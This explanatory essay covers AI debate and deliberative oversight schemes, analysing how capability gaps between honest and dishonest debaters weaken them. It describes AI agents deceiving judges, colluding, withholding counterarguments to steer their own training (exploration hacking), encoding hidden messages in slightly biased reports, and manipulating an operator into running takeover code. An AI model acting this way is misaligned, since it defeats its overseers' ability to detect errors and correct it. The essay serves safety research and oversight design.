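# How capability gaps between aligned and unaligned agents limit debate and other deliberative safety schemes

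## What are deliberative safety schemes, and what does capability mean in them?

A deliberative safety scheme is a procedure in which AI agents argue with one another so that a judge, or the group of agents itself, reaches an answer that people can trust. Such schemes are part of scalable oversight, the area of AI safety research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) formalizes the task as getting an AI system to compute a function *f* that people cannot compute themselves. People therefore need a way to train the system towards *f* and a way to check that the trained system computes it.

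How hard the check is depends on the task. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, ordered tasks by difficulty. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block. Hardly anyone could work out the motor commands for a robot's backflip, but anyone can see whether the robot has done one. On harder tasks, a person can read an answer and its explanation and still not know whether the answer is right, because its flaw is too subtle. Another system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may have a flaw that also needs pointing out, and so on. They proposed debate between AI agents as the natural limit of this series.

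Ignorance would be the only problem if every system tried to help, but some may not. An aligned agent tries to bring about what its human principals want, which here means helping them reach the correct answer. An unaligned agent has other aims, and it is malicious if it tries to make the deliberation reach a wrong answer. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, published on Cold Takes, illustrates the problem with an eight-year-old who owns a company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can ask every candidate for a strategy and choose the one whose explanation makes the most sense. But the child does not know which strategies are good, and so may hire someone with a terrible plan that sounded fine, or a schemer who is after the company's money. The child might do better by letting the candidates criticize each other's plans.

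### Judged debate and group deliberation

Deliberative safety schemes fall into two families, and a medical decision shows how they differ. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, based on a 2019 talk, opens with someone who must choose between keeping their glasses and having laser eye surgery but doesn't feel like the best person to decide.

In a judged debate, two debaters argue opposite sides of a question and may attack each other's claims. A judge, who may be a human or a model weaker than the debaters, then decides who made the better case. For example, two eye specialists might argue for and against an operation in front of the patient, who acts as the judge. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, compares this to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

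In a group deliberation, five specialists compare opinions without the patient, some change their minds, and they vote on the answer the patient gets. Researchers use the word "debate" for both this and judged debate, so *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) separates the two in the same way. Researchers who let language models talk in rounds and then take a majority vote have mostly wanted better facts and reasoning from the models, whereas those who put a judge in charge have mostly wanted oversight. The difference matters when a specialist is dishonest, because he has to fool the patient in a judged debate but win over enough colleagues to carry the vote in a group deliberation.

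### The rules of the debate game

The judged debate of Irving and his co-authors is a game with five rules:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states its answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

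The judge follows a plain instruction, such as to choose the agent who said "the most useful true thing". The rules do not force either agent to lie, and both may defend the same answer. To test whether truth has an advantage, experimenters make one agent the honest debater, who defends the correct answer, and the other the dishonest debater, who defends a wrong one. These roles are separate from alignment, since an aligned agent can play the dishonest debater and an unaligned one can argue for the truth if that is how to win. Debate is also mainly used for training, and afterward people can stop after rule 2 and take the answer.

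The paper's example is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who decided at this point would pick Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The judge had not thought of passports and now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge's feeling of certainty is a bad reason to stop, since the judge could have felt sure of Bali after the opening answers and sure of Alaska one statement later.

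If Alice had used her second turn to say that Hawaii would be better still, she ought to lose, because she would be admitting that Alaska was the wrong answer, even though friends planning a trip would welcome the suggestion. This strictness keeps debates short. All the points and counterpoints about holidays form a tree too large for any judge to read, and the two agents follow a single path through it. Irving and colleagues compare the path to one game of Go between strong players. A novice cannot tell whether an opening move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, was good. But if another copy of AlphaZero plays the best countermoves it can find until the game ends, the novice only has to count the score.

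"Zero-sum" means that whatever one player gains, the other loses. In the simple version, exactly one agent wins. In a variant, the judge gives Alice a score *a* between −1 and 1, and Bob gets −*a*. Irving and colleagues reject rewarding both agents whenever both are honest, because nobody can define honesty for the judge in advance. If both agents could win, they might settle on false stories that agree with each other. This would be collusion, or secret cooperation between agents whom the scheme expects to oppose each other. The zero-sum rule removes the motive for it within the game.

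A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. Now consider a holiday debate that ends after the two opening answers, with a judge who can always tell which of two destinations is better. If Alice names anything short of the best destination, Bob can win by naming a better one, so her only safe opening is the best destination. Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the full game, both agents likewise tell the truth as convincingly as they can. This depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

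The outcome of a debate also depends on the players, because an equilibrium assumes that each one finds its best reply. If Bob did not know about expedited passports, the holiday debate would end one statement earlier, Alice would win, and the traveller would go to Alaska. This would happen without the judge making any mistake that a careful person could have avoided.

### Ten programs, one or two of them helpful

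In the debate game, the rewards are supposed to make the agents honest. Paul Christiano, later a co-author of the debate paper, set out an older proposal in *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, which starts with agents who already have their own aims, good or bad. It is the clearest early statement of this mixed case. The post is undated, but he last edited the index page of its blog, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, on 2 February 2016, so he probably wrote it at least two years before the debate paper appeared in May 2018.

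Christiano imagines someone who owns ten programs, each a human-level agent, and wants to get useful work from them. The owner suspects that at least one or two will behave helpfully and that the others may be malicious. Each program runs in its own environment, slowly by default, and starts with a budget of points that it can spend on extra computation. At any time, a program can propose an action, such as an instruction for a robot, a message for the owner or a change to the scheme. It claims that the owner would approve the action and estimates how many points the owner would give for the time spent thinking it up. Any other program can challenge the action or the estimate. The proposer and challenger then argue, and the owner arbitrates. If no challenge succeeds, the owner takes the action and gives the proposer the points. Otherwise, the owner drops the action and gives the challenger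 points taken from the proposer.

This scheme involves many agents, as in group deliberation, but their human owner has the last word, as in judged debate. The owner may not have time to judge every argument, since the arguments may be very frequent and complicated, and the agents very clever. Christiano proposes that the agents bet points on what the owner would believe after hearing both sides. If they all expect the same verdict, the owner doesn't need to hear the arguments and can save attention for claims on which the agents strongly disagree.

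Christiano says he does not know whether this would work, but guesses that "it would work iff the arguments worked" ("iff" means "if and only if"). When the arguments work, helpful agents can take points from malicious agents that interfere with them. If the arguments fail, a malicious agent can presumably block good proposals and collect a payment each time.

The owner could try to use the arguments to find out which programs are helpful, and then delete the rest. Christiano agrees that this would be the most important thing to learn, but he thinks it may be a particularly difficult problem, because perhaps none of the agents wants to be helpful in every context, or one does and nobody can easily tell. People may want helpful behaviour before that problem is solved.

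All ten programs are human-level by stipulation. The helpful ones may be outnumbered eight to two, but none of the others is described as more capable. Although Christiano does not say so, the points could upset that balance over time, because an agent that wins its early arguments can use its points to get more computation for later ones, whichever side it is on.

### What one agent can have more of than another

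An honest agent can lose because of a capability gap in any of four things, which the word "cleverer" does not distinguish.

One kind of capability is knowledge, such as whether Bob knows about expedited passports. Knowledge is also the easiest kind to manipulate in an experiment, and Irving and colleagues used it in place of the others. They wanted to study debaters who think better than the judge, but they had no such debaters in 2018, so they let the debaters see something that the judge could not.

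Computing time is another part of capability. An agent that can examine thousands of possible replies before speaking will do better than one that has the same facts but can examine only a handful. In Christiano's scheme, computing time can be bought.

Skill at finding flaws is separate from knowledge and time. An agent may know all about passports and have plenty of time, yet fail to notice that "your passport won't arrive in time" assumes the ordinary service. Irving and colleagues worried that training could weaken this skill. Once both agents became honest, they would get no practice at catching lies and would forget how. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while.

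Capability also includes skill at persuasion, which determines whether a correct objection has any effect on the listener. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites 2024 work by Durmus and colleagues in which persuasiveness grew with size and capability within Anthropic's Claude family of models. A bigger model is therefore likely to be better at persuasion as well as at the other skills. But a debater can have one skill and lack another, so an honest debater that finds the fatal flaw in an argument can still lose by explaining it badly.

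A capability gap can exist between the agents and the judge, or between the opposing agents. The gap between the agents and the judge is the reason for having a debate at all, since a judge as capable as the debaters could answer the question alone. Opposing agents are at parity when they are about equally capable.

In the 2018 experiment, the two agents knew far more than the judge but had the same knowledge and computing time as each other. Both were programs that saw a whole image of a handwritten digit. The judge, a small image classifier, saw at most six pixels, which the programs took turns revealing. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest program chose the pixels, and each had to declare its digit in advance, the judge sided with the honest one on 88.9% of the images. Both programs chose their moves with the same search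 procedure, using 10,000 simulated continuations per move. The scoring favoured the dishonest program, which could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed. The result is good evidence that debate can help a judge who knows far less than the debaters, but it doesn't show what happens when one debater is weaker than the other.

Later experiments have often kept this shape. Researchers typically frame them as "sandwiching", in which an AI system that can do the task but may not share human intentions sits between a non-expert human and a human expert, whose answers serve as the reference. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also recommends that the gap between judge and debaters should ideally span several capabilities, such as reasoning and factual knowledge, rather than access to information alone. This makes the gap between debaters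 and judge more realistic, but the setup still doesn't match a weak debater against a strong one. Debate relies on both debaters. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it as two adversaries exposing each other's errors, which makes the judge's work easier. If only one debater can expose errors, the judge hears only about the other's errors.

### Why the trusted agent is likely to be the weaker one

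There are good reasons to expect a capability gap between aligned and unaligned agents in practice, though they are arguments about incentives rather than records of what AI companies do.

People come to trust a model by examining it over time, so the systems they trust most will tend to be older ones. The system they most want to check is the one that has just finished training, which is probably the most capable so far. Cost also favors a less capable checker, because one that must look at everything a large model produces is expensive to run unless it is smaller than that model.

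Caution can also lead people to rely on trusted systems that are weaker than the strongest ones available. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a future in which people hand over nearly all the work of managing AI risk to AI systems, and its author thinks it is safest to do so with systems only a bit above the minimum capability needed.

Safety training may also make agents less capable. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that an agent might need more capacity to defend an answer in debate than to know it, in which case agents trained by debate would be weaker than agents trained in other ways. They had some hope that the effect would be small or even reversed, because looking for counterarguments to one's own position is a good way to think.

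A developer can avoid the capability gap by having a copy of the new model check it. In self-play, where a model trains against copies of itself, both debaters have the same weights and therefore the same knowledge and skills. But if the new model is unaligned, so is its copy, and only the reward for winning would make either of them tell the truth. A developer who wants an opponent with a record of good behaviour has to use an older model, because new models don't have one yet.

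## Why do these schemes assume equally capable agents?

The case for debate rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They add that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question. The claim compares the tasks of two different agents, a liar who has to build a falsehood that survives questioning and an opponent who has to find the flaw in it. Knowing which task is harder is enough to predict the winner only if the two agents are about equally capable. A chess grandmaster playing without a queen, for example, will still beat most beginners.

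Irving and colleagues acknowledge, but only in a late section on refinements, that debate needs two debaters of roughly equal strength. Otherwise, a much stronger Alice could get away with lies because Bob wouldn't manage to refute them.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states the central assumption slightly differently, as a requirement that telling the truth be easier for the agent than lying. This compares two options for the same agent. If both debaters are copies of one model, the two versions of the assumption are nearly equivalent. But a strong agent may find the truth easier to defend than a lie and still lie successfully against a weaker opponent. The paper also raises the question of whether the assumption holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

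### What optimal play asks of the refuter

Irving and colleagues support their claim with a theorem about perfect players. They replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. *H* reads the question *q* and the debaters' statements and answers yes or no. In a debate of two statements, Alice says *x* to get a yes and Bob replies *y* to get a no. If both play optimally, Alice wins exactly when

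∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when there is some statement *x* for which *H* answers yes whatever Bob replies. Longer debates add more of these alternating "there is" and "for every" clauses, and each addition lets the same judge settle harder questions. With no debate, the judge can settle only what it can compute itself. With one statement from one agent, it can settle any question whose answer it can check once somebody supplies the right evidence. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

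The words "for every" in the formula cover all the replies Bob could make, but in an actual debate he makes only one. If a single reply in a million exposes Alice's statement as false, he has to find it, just as he had to know about expedited passports in the holiday debate.

Two perfect players are equally capable by definition, so the theorem needs no separate condition about parity. Real players are imperfect, so their equal capability has to be assumed separately. Irving and colleagues accept that only approximately optimal play is achievable. They hope that agents near the equilibrium would still try to be honest and would merely miss some arguments, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

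### Counting primes with a fallible opponent

One of their examples, counting primes, shows what the refuter has to do. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2²⁰ (1,048,576). The right answer is 82,025, but Alice claims 82,026. The judge can't count them all. Alice must also say how many primes are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. The true counts are 43,390 and 38,635. Since her total is wrong, at least one of her half counts must be wrong, and Bob, the refuter, has to say which. Alice then splits that half in two, Bob picks the quarter with a wrong count, and so on. After 20 halvings, they reach a single number that Alice says is prime and that isn't. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that one number is prime.

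If Alice tells the truth from the start and makes no slips, Bob has no way to win. Optimal play is therefore honest.

But Bob can lose if he makes a single mistake. If he points to a half for which Alice gave the true count, she can answer truthfully down to the last number and win, even though her total is false. Bob therefore has to be right 20 times in a row. If he is right 99% of the time at each step and his errors are independent, he wins 0.99²⁰ of the debates, or about 82%. If he is right 95% of the time, he wins about 36%.

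Bigger questions make it worse. Counting the primes below 2⁶⁴ takes 64 halvings.

| Bob's accuracy at each step | Debates won, 20 halvings | Debates won, 64 halvings |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 94% |
| 99% | 82% | 53% |
| 95% | 36% | 4% |

The independence assumption may underestimate Bob's chances of winning. If his errors cluster in a few especially hard debates, he will win more often than the table shows for the same average accuracy. But the assumption may also overestimate his chances, because Alice chooses where to put the false count. If she knows which ranges Bob tends to get wrong, she can hide the extra prime there every time, and he will do worse than his accuracy on ordinary ranges implies.

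Alice needs ability too. To make things as hard as possible for Bob, she has to keep one half true at every step, which requires knowing the true counts. If she can't count, she will probably get both halves wrong, and then Bob can safely pick either. Exact counting takes a lot of computation, since the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps for *n*-bit numbers, or about four billion steps for 64 bits. If Alice can do this computation and Bob can't, they are badly mismatched, even if they are equally clever in every other way.

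### Go, and the use of copies

The comparison with Go depends on parity for a related reason. A player can win because of a better position or greater skill, and the final score doesn't show which. Irving and colleagues say both that one game between strong players is evidence of which moves were best and that an amateur can guess which of two professionals is better by watching them play once. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses the game as evidence of which player is better.

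Debate works only if the result is evidence about the question being debated, rather than about the debaters' skill. The traveller in the holiday debate wants to know whether Alaska is a better choice than Bali, not whether Alice argues better than Bob. A game's result is evidence about the position when the players are evenly matched, because their skill roughly cancels out. But if a professional beats a beginner, a novice who counts the score learns almost nothing about the opening move.

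Go also has rules that determine who has won, and players can't change the result by persuasion. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) concedes that only a small number of problems come in the form of a two-player zero-sum game. For the rest, a judge has to replace the rules, so the stronger debater can also win by swaying the judge.

Irving and colleagues consider parity easy to achieve, since debaters trained by self-play are copies of one model. Self-play also makes the task harder gradually. If both debaters start out random, each at first only has to beat a random opponent, and then has to improve as the other does. The same method had already produced very strong players of Go, chess and shogi. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) adds a theoretical argument for self-play. Where a suitable protocol exists, the side with the correct answer has the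 larger expected payoff even if its computing time is limited.

Copies still differ in one respect, the order in which they speak. In the six-pixel experiment with handwritten digits, when the liar declared its digit in advance, the honest program won 87.4% of games when it moved first and 90.4% when it moved second. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit, moving second raised the honest program's win rate by 14 percentage points, from 67.4% to 81.5%. Irving and colleagues point out that developers could measure and reduce such an advantage, for example by having both debaters speak at once.

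A harder problem is that both copies can be bad at debating. If honest debaters forget how to catch lies, as Irving and his co-authors feared, both copies forget and stay equally matched. Developers can sometimes prevent this by training a model against a pool of its earlier versions, as DeepMind did for its first AlphaGo program but not for later ones. Equal ability would also not help if lying were easier than refuting a lie, contrary to debate's central claim, because self-play would then produce two good liars.

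### Christiano's stronger critic

Christiano asked for more than parity in Arbital's *Adversarial collaboration*, another post from his AI control blog. In it, an employer has hired much smarter people to design an AI that will act on its own. Testing won't settle whether the design is good, because an AI that shared the employees' values would behave well while the employer was watching. Rewarding whatever sounds convincing is risky too. Christiano suggests having team A try to produce a design that the employer will think is good, while team B tries to convince the employer that it isn't.

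Ideally, he writes, team B would be smarter than team A, know more, and have longer to think. It should also know everything team A knows and overhear as much of team A's thinking as possible, which would make it very difficult for team A to mislead anyone on purpose.

He can ask for this because the two teams have fixed jobs, so the employer knows which one is the critic and can give it the better people. In the debate game, either side might be telling the truth, and if people knew which side to strengthen, they wouldn't need the debate. Making the critic too strong is also usually the less serious mistake, because the employer may lose a good design, whereas a weak critic may lead the employer to build a dangerous AI.

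Christiano does consider the second mistake. A team B much smarter than team A may always find some reason why a proposal is suboptimal. It may also claim that the problems are serious but too subtle to explain, make desperate emotional appeals, or try to frighten the person who would carry out the plan. He doesn't think this is a big problem, because team A can answer criticisms or change its design over several rounds, and the employer can require that flaws be significant, since a design doesn't have to be perfect to be worth accepting. If team B seems to be winning by tricks, the employer can call a tie, which means dropping the idea but paying team B nothing.

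These remedies are sensible, but they work best when the gap is moderate. Rebuttals help only if team A can follow the criticism well enough to answer it. The employer has to decide whether a flaw is significant, and a much smarter critic could distort that decision. A tie takes away team B's reward, but the good idea is still lost. Sometimes there is no cautious option. A patient who must decide today whether to have an operation takes a risk either way, so a critic who can discredit any proposal is no safer than one who can discredit none. The Arbital post offers the hope that a good enough idea will look good however smart team B is, which may be true of some ideas.

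### Equal weights, unequal effort

Christiano also saw that team B might hold back its criticism of a proposal it secretly wanted the employer to accept. He proposed making the rewards so large that both teams would care much more about winning than about what the employer did next.

This answer is less secure for a trained model. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that preceded a reward more likely, so it can strengthen only behaviour the model has tried. A model could therefore deliberately avoid certain strategies so that training would not reinforce them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues give the example of debaters who withhold certain good counterarguments to keep humans from learning about them.

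Two debaters with identical weights could both let a lie pass. Bob would be able to refute Alice's lie but would stay silent because of what training would turn the model into. The zero-sum rule gives him a reason to object, but only within the game, and this motive lies outside it. Alice, as a copy, would probably share the motive. The judge would hear no objection to the lie, even though the debaters were equally capable.

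Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, treat the problem as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Theirs is a sketch for a hypothetical system: an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, on tasks that would take people one or two weeks. It sends out something like a research paper, and then the datacentre resets. The argument that this is safe depends on four key claims:

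1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment, because the developers keep training the system through debates about its work.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

Exploration hacking threatens the first claim. In a global equilibrium, neither debater could do better with any other policy, including ones it has never tried. Training can settle well short of this. It looks finished because rewards have stopped rising and no small change helps, even though a much better policy remains unused.

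The developers would therefore need evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees. In 2025 the group wrote that it did not know how to get robust guarantees and called this a major gap in the argument. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. Another is to sample many answers from a trusted model and keep the best, which gives a lower bound on what the debaters should have discovered.

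Each test has an obvious weakness. If Bob is holding back too, he may go on doing so during the extra training. The trusted model is likely to be less capable than the debaters, in which case even its best answers will set a low bar. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that developers will need new methods for looking inside the models. They remain optimistic, partly because developers need only find out whether a model has forgone rewards it could have had, which is a narrower question than whether it is scheming. They also admit that they know very little about how serious exploration hacking is, and they call their belief that it is the main obstacle to reaching the right equilibrium "mostly a hunch".

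Their sketch also departs from strict parity. It would use prover-estimator debate, in which Alice breaks her answer into subclaims and Bob estimates how probable each one is. This is meant to stop Alice from winning with an obfuscated argument, a false argument with so many steps that neither side can feasibly find the faulty one. The sketch allows Bob to need more computing than Alice, by up to a polynomial factor, which could be a lot in practice. A copy of Alice with only her computing budget might then be too weak an opponent for her.

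Even if both debaters were equally skilled and made their full effort, one could still serve a hidden aim through her choice of true arguments. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) observe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many different sets of true arguments can lead to the same correct verdict. In the protocol they analyse, Alice reports a series of probabilities and Bob may challenge any one of them. The judge rules against Alice only if the disputed figure is off by more than a set tolerance, so she can shift every report slightly in one direction and still win. Each report conveys very little of her hidden message, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A stronger Bob would not prevent this, because no single report breaks the rules. As a partial fix, Holland and colleagues let the cross-examiner look for a persistent bias across several rounds, which gives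 the judge more work.

### Can debate be safe without being competitive?

*The “AI Debate” Debate*, an online exchange, deals with what happens when the honest side can't keep up. Its opening post expresses little concern about judges who are out of their depth, because if debate gives poor answers, people can adjust the rules until it works, or give up, without catastrophe. The post's concern is that a debater might trick the human operator into running code that takes over the world and then settles the debate in that debater's favour. To prevent this, the post proposes shutting the human moderator in a box and ending the debate when the moderator comes out. Code that runs afterward can't change who won, so the debaters have no incentive to ask for it.

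A commenter whom others in the thread call Paul, very probably Christiano, replies that a scheme like debate is unlikely to be safe "without being approximately competitive". He says people need honest answers so that they can use them against an agent that may be malicious. If that agent can think of things the honest answers don't cover, people are hardly better off than if they were supervising a much smarter AI without help. He argues similarly that debate uses aligned agents to guide another agent's training, and that if they can't compete with that agent, it will eventually settle into behaviour that kills the people in charge.

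The post's author objects that "competitive" is being used with two meanings. An overseer may need to match the system it oversees, but that doesn't mean either has to match the best system in another laboratory. A leading project might be months ahead of everyone else, perhaps more than a year, and could use the time to proceed carefully. The commenter answers that this amounts to throttling the stronger system so that it won't overpower its overseer, and that it isn't clear how to keep such an arrangement stable. He would rather have an overseer that can compete. He also thinks safety without competitiveness matters mainly when one project has a very large lead, which the post's author thinks is fairly likely.

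A better objection is that even equally capable agents may not make these schemes safe. Imagine two equally good basketball players shooting at the same hoop from opposite sides, each trying to score first. Their balls may collide again and again, but if the shot isn't too difficult, one will probably go in. Two debaters who would both take over the world if they could are in the same position, so their being evenly matched is little comfort.

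The author and the commenter are partly talking about different dangers. A box around the moderator removes one motive for manipulation, but it doesn't help the moderator work out who is right. Parity between the debaters may help with that, but it doesn't stop two capable debaters from both manipulating the moderator. The commenter has the stronger case on exposing lies, and the author's distinction makes it more precise by showing that the honest agent has to keep up with its opponent, regardless of how capable other laboratories' agents are. Neither says how close in capability "approximately" equal agents have to be.

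Irving and colleagues also worried that a debater might suddenly try to manipulate the judge. Debate is safer if the agents stay honest throughout training, and safer still if an honest opponent can correct a sudden, large defection. Irving and colleagues thought that a system with only the first protection would probably not be stable after a large shock. Honest agents that are much weaker than the defector can't correct it, so the system then has only the first protection.

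## Can a weaker honest agent beat a stronger dishonest one?

A weaker honest agent can beat a stronger dishonest one in some tasks, even when the opponent has vastly more computing power. In these tasks, the stronger agent can't increase the amount of work the weaker one has to do. But a dishonest agent that can choose how to structure its argument may make the argument so hard to refute that even an equally capable honest agent loses. Most of the evidence is mathematical, and the proofs assume that the judge evaluates simple enough steps correctly, so they don't cover judges who are swayed by rhetoric.

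### One honest server among many

The clearest case comes from cloud computing. A client with a weak computer sends a long program to several servers, and they send back different answers. The client can't rerun the program and doesn't know which servers to trust. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) showed that the client can still find the right answer if at least one server is honest. In the paper's method, refereed delegation of computation, the client acts as a referee, finding the first step at which two servers disagree and carrying out that step itself. A majority vote wouldn't work because most of the servers may be dishonest.

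Suppose a program starts with the number 1 and then, eight times in a row, doubles it and adds 1. An honest server runs the program correctly, while a dishonest one leaves out the addition in step 6.

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest server | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 |
| Dishonest server | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 126 | 253 | 507 |

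The servers report 511 and 507. The referee asks each for its value after step 4, and both report 31. It asks about step 6 and gets 127 and 126. It asks about step 5, and both report 63, so the disagreement begins in step 6. The referee only has to work out that 2 × 63 + 1 is 127. It needed three questions for a program with eight steps. Doubling the program's length adds one question, so a program with a trillion steps needs about 40.

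A cleverer server can't avoid being caught by changing its answers during the search. If it had reported 127 after step 6, it would still have needed a wrong step to get from there to 507 in the remaining two. Throughout the search, the referee has an earlier value on which the servers agree and a later one on which they differ, so there is always a wrong step somewhere in between. The dishonest server can choose where to put it, but the referee can check any step. The honest server only has to report its own record and never has to judge where the lie is, as Bob had to when he and Alice counted primes.

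Having more dishonest servers doesn't change the result either. *VerSum*, by van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, describes a system of this kind for computations over the Bitcoin ledger, in which the client learns the correct result even if all the dishonest servers cooperate to deceive it. When the referee catches a server in a wrong step, it ignores that server from then on. However, according to *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), which deals with similar disputes over blockchain computations, the effort grows with the number of competitors until disputes among many parties become impractical. A large group of dishonest servers might therefore delay the correct result.

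The dishonest server may be far more powerful than the honest one, as long as it can't break the hash function the protocol relies on. A real program may use gigabytes of memory, which is too much to send to the referee after every question, so the servers send a hash, a short fingerprint of the memory's contents. A server that could feasibly find two different contents with the same fingerprint would break the hash function, and could then commit itself to one state of the memory and later show the referee another. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal version, adds a one-round protocol that is statistically secure, which means that even a cheater with unlimited computing power would have only a tiny chance of succeeding. But that protocol covers a narrower range of computations, roughly those that many processors working in parallel can finish very quickly.

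The method is practical. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and ran it on live cloud servers. *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that a later protocol of this type is in commercial use among competing agents, where it gives them an incentive to be truthful. But the method requires a program whose every step the referee can run, and no such program can determine whether Alaska is a better destination than Bali for the traveller.

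### When some of the steps are human judgements

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, then at Google DeepMind, extends the idea to reasoning in which some steps are human judgements, such as whether a passage in a contract is correct. It treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a question in a single step without revealing how. Classical theorems show how a weak verifier can check the claims of a single, very powerful prover, but the main ones fail once the computation can consult an oracle, so the method needs two debaters.

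In a "doubly efficient" debate, the judge and the honest debater both do a limited amount of work. The original theory of debate assumed both debaters had unlimited computing power, so it couldn't show whether an honest debater with ordinary resources would win.

Suppose a set of instructions *M* answers a yes-or-no question *x* in at most *T* steps, some of which consult human judgement. Let *L* be the set of questions to which the correct answer is yes. Alice claims that *x* is in *L* and Bob denies it. The judge *V* outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. A protocol works if it comes with efficient strategies *A* for Alice and *B* for Bob such that

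- if *x* ∈ *L*, then P[*V*(*A*, *B*′) = 1] ≥ *c* for every *B*′;
- if *x* ∉ *L*, then P[*V*(*A*′, *B*) = 1] ≤ *s* for every *A*′,

where *c* is more than one half and *s* is less. In words, whoever defends the correct answer wins more often than not, whatever the other side does. The opponents *A*′ and *B*′ range over all possible strategies, including those that take exponentially many steps. Only the honest strategies *A* and *B* have to be efficient.

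The simplest version of the theorem assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. In its protocol, the honest debater always wins using O(*T* log *T*) steps, while the judge uses O(*l* log *T*) steps and consults human judgement a constant number of times. *l* is the length of a question to the human, and O(…) means "growing no faster than this, up to a constant factor". If the argument's length *T* grows from a thousand steps to a million, the bound on the honest debater's work rises about 2,000-fold, the bound on the judge's work doubles, and the number of human judgements stays the same. None of these bounds depends on the opponent's strength.

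In the protocol, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. If Alice's answer is false, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it by running *M* himself and comparing the steps. If her answer is true and she has followed *M*, there is no wrong step for Bob to find. This version also uses cross-examination, in which each side and the judge can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. The judge can also look up parts of the transcript without reading it all. Without cross-examination, Alice and Bob go back to the halving search of refereed delegation, and the judge's work then depends on how much memory the computation needs.

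People's judgments vary, so the researchers also allow for an oracle that gives different answers at different times. In their example, someone wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions tell Alice to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. She leaves one out and estimates a 75% probability that a human rater would see such a flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

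With judgements like these, the honest debater is guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning. If the two sides hold 101 independent debates and the majority decides, the honest side wins about 98% of the time. The human work now grows with *K*², where *K* measures how far small errors in individual judgements can shift the final answer. The savings disappear once *K* reaches the square root of *T*, so debating an argument of 10,000 steps saves much work only if *K* is well below 100.

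The theorem applies only if a careful person could have checked the whole argument by reading every step, however long that took. Alice must be able to write out the whole argument. Both debaters must also predict very accurately what a human would say about any step, because they rely on their own knowledge of human judgement during the debate. The researchers leave open what happens when human judgement is wrong on some questions.

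They also consider cases in which nobody supplies the instructions and Alice has to devise a plan and justify it. The theorem then counts only the work the honest debater does after it has the plan. A weak but honest Bob can refute any false plan from a much stronger Alice, because he only has to check what she has written. If Alice is the weak but honest one, however, she may never think of a good plan to defend. A trusted but less capable agent is therefore better suited to criticizing plans than to proposing them.

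### Arguments with a fault nobody can find

Writing out every step of an argument takes a lot of work. A programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. In recursive debate, the debaters instead leave most of the argument unwritten and expand only the part in dispute, as in the prime-counting debate. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano were testing this form of debate with human debaters and judges when they ran into problems.

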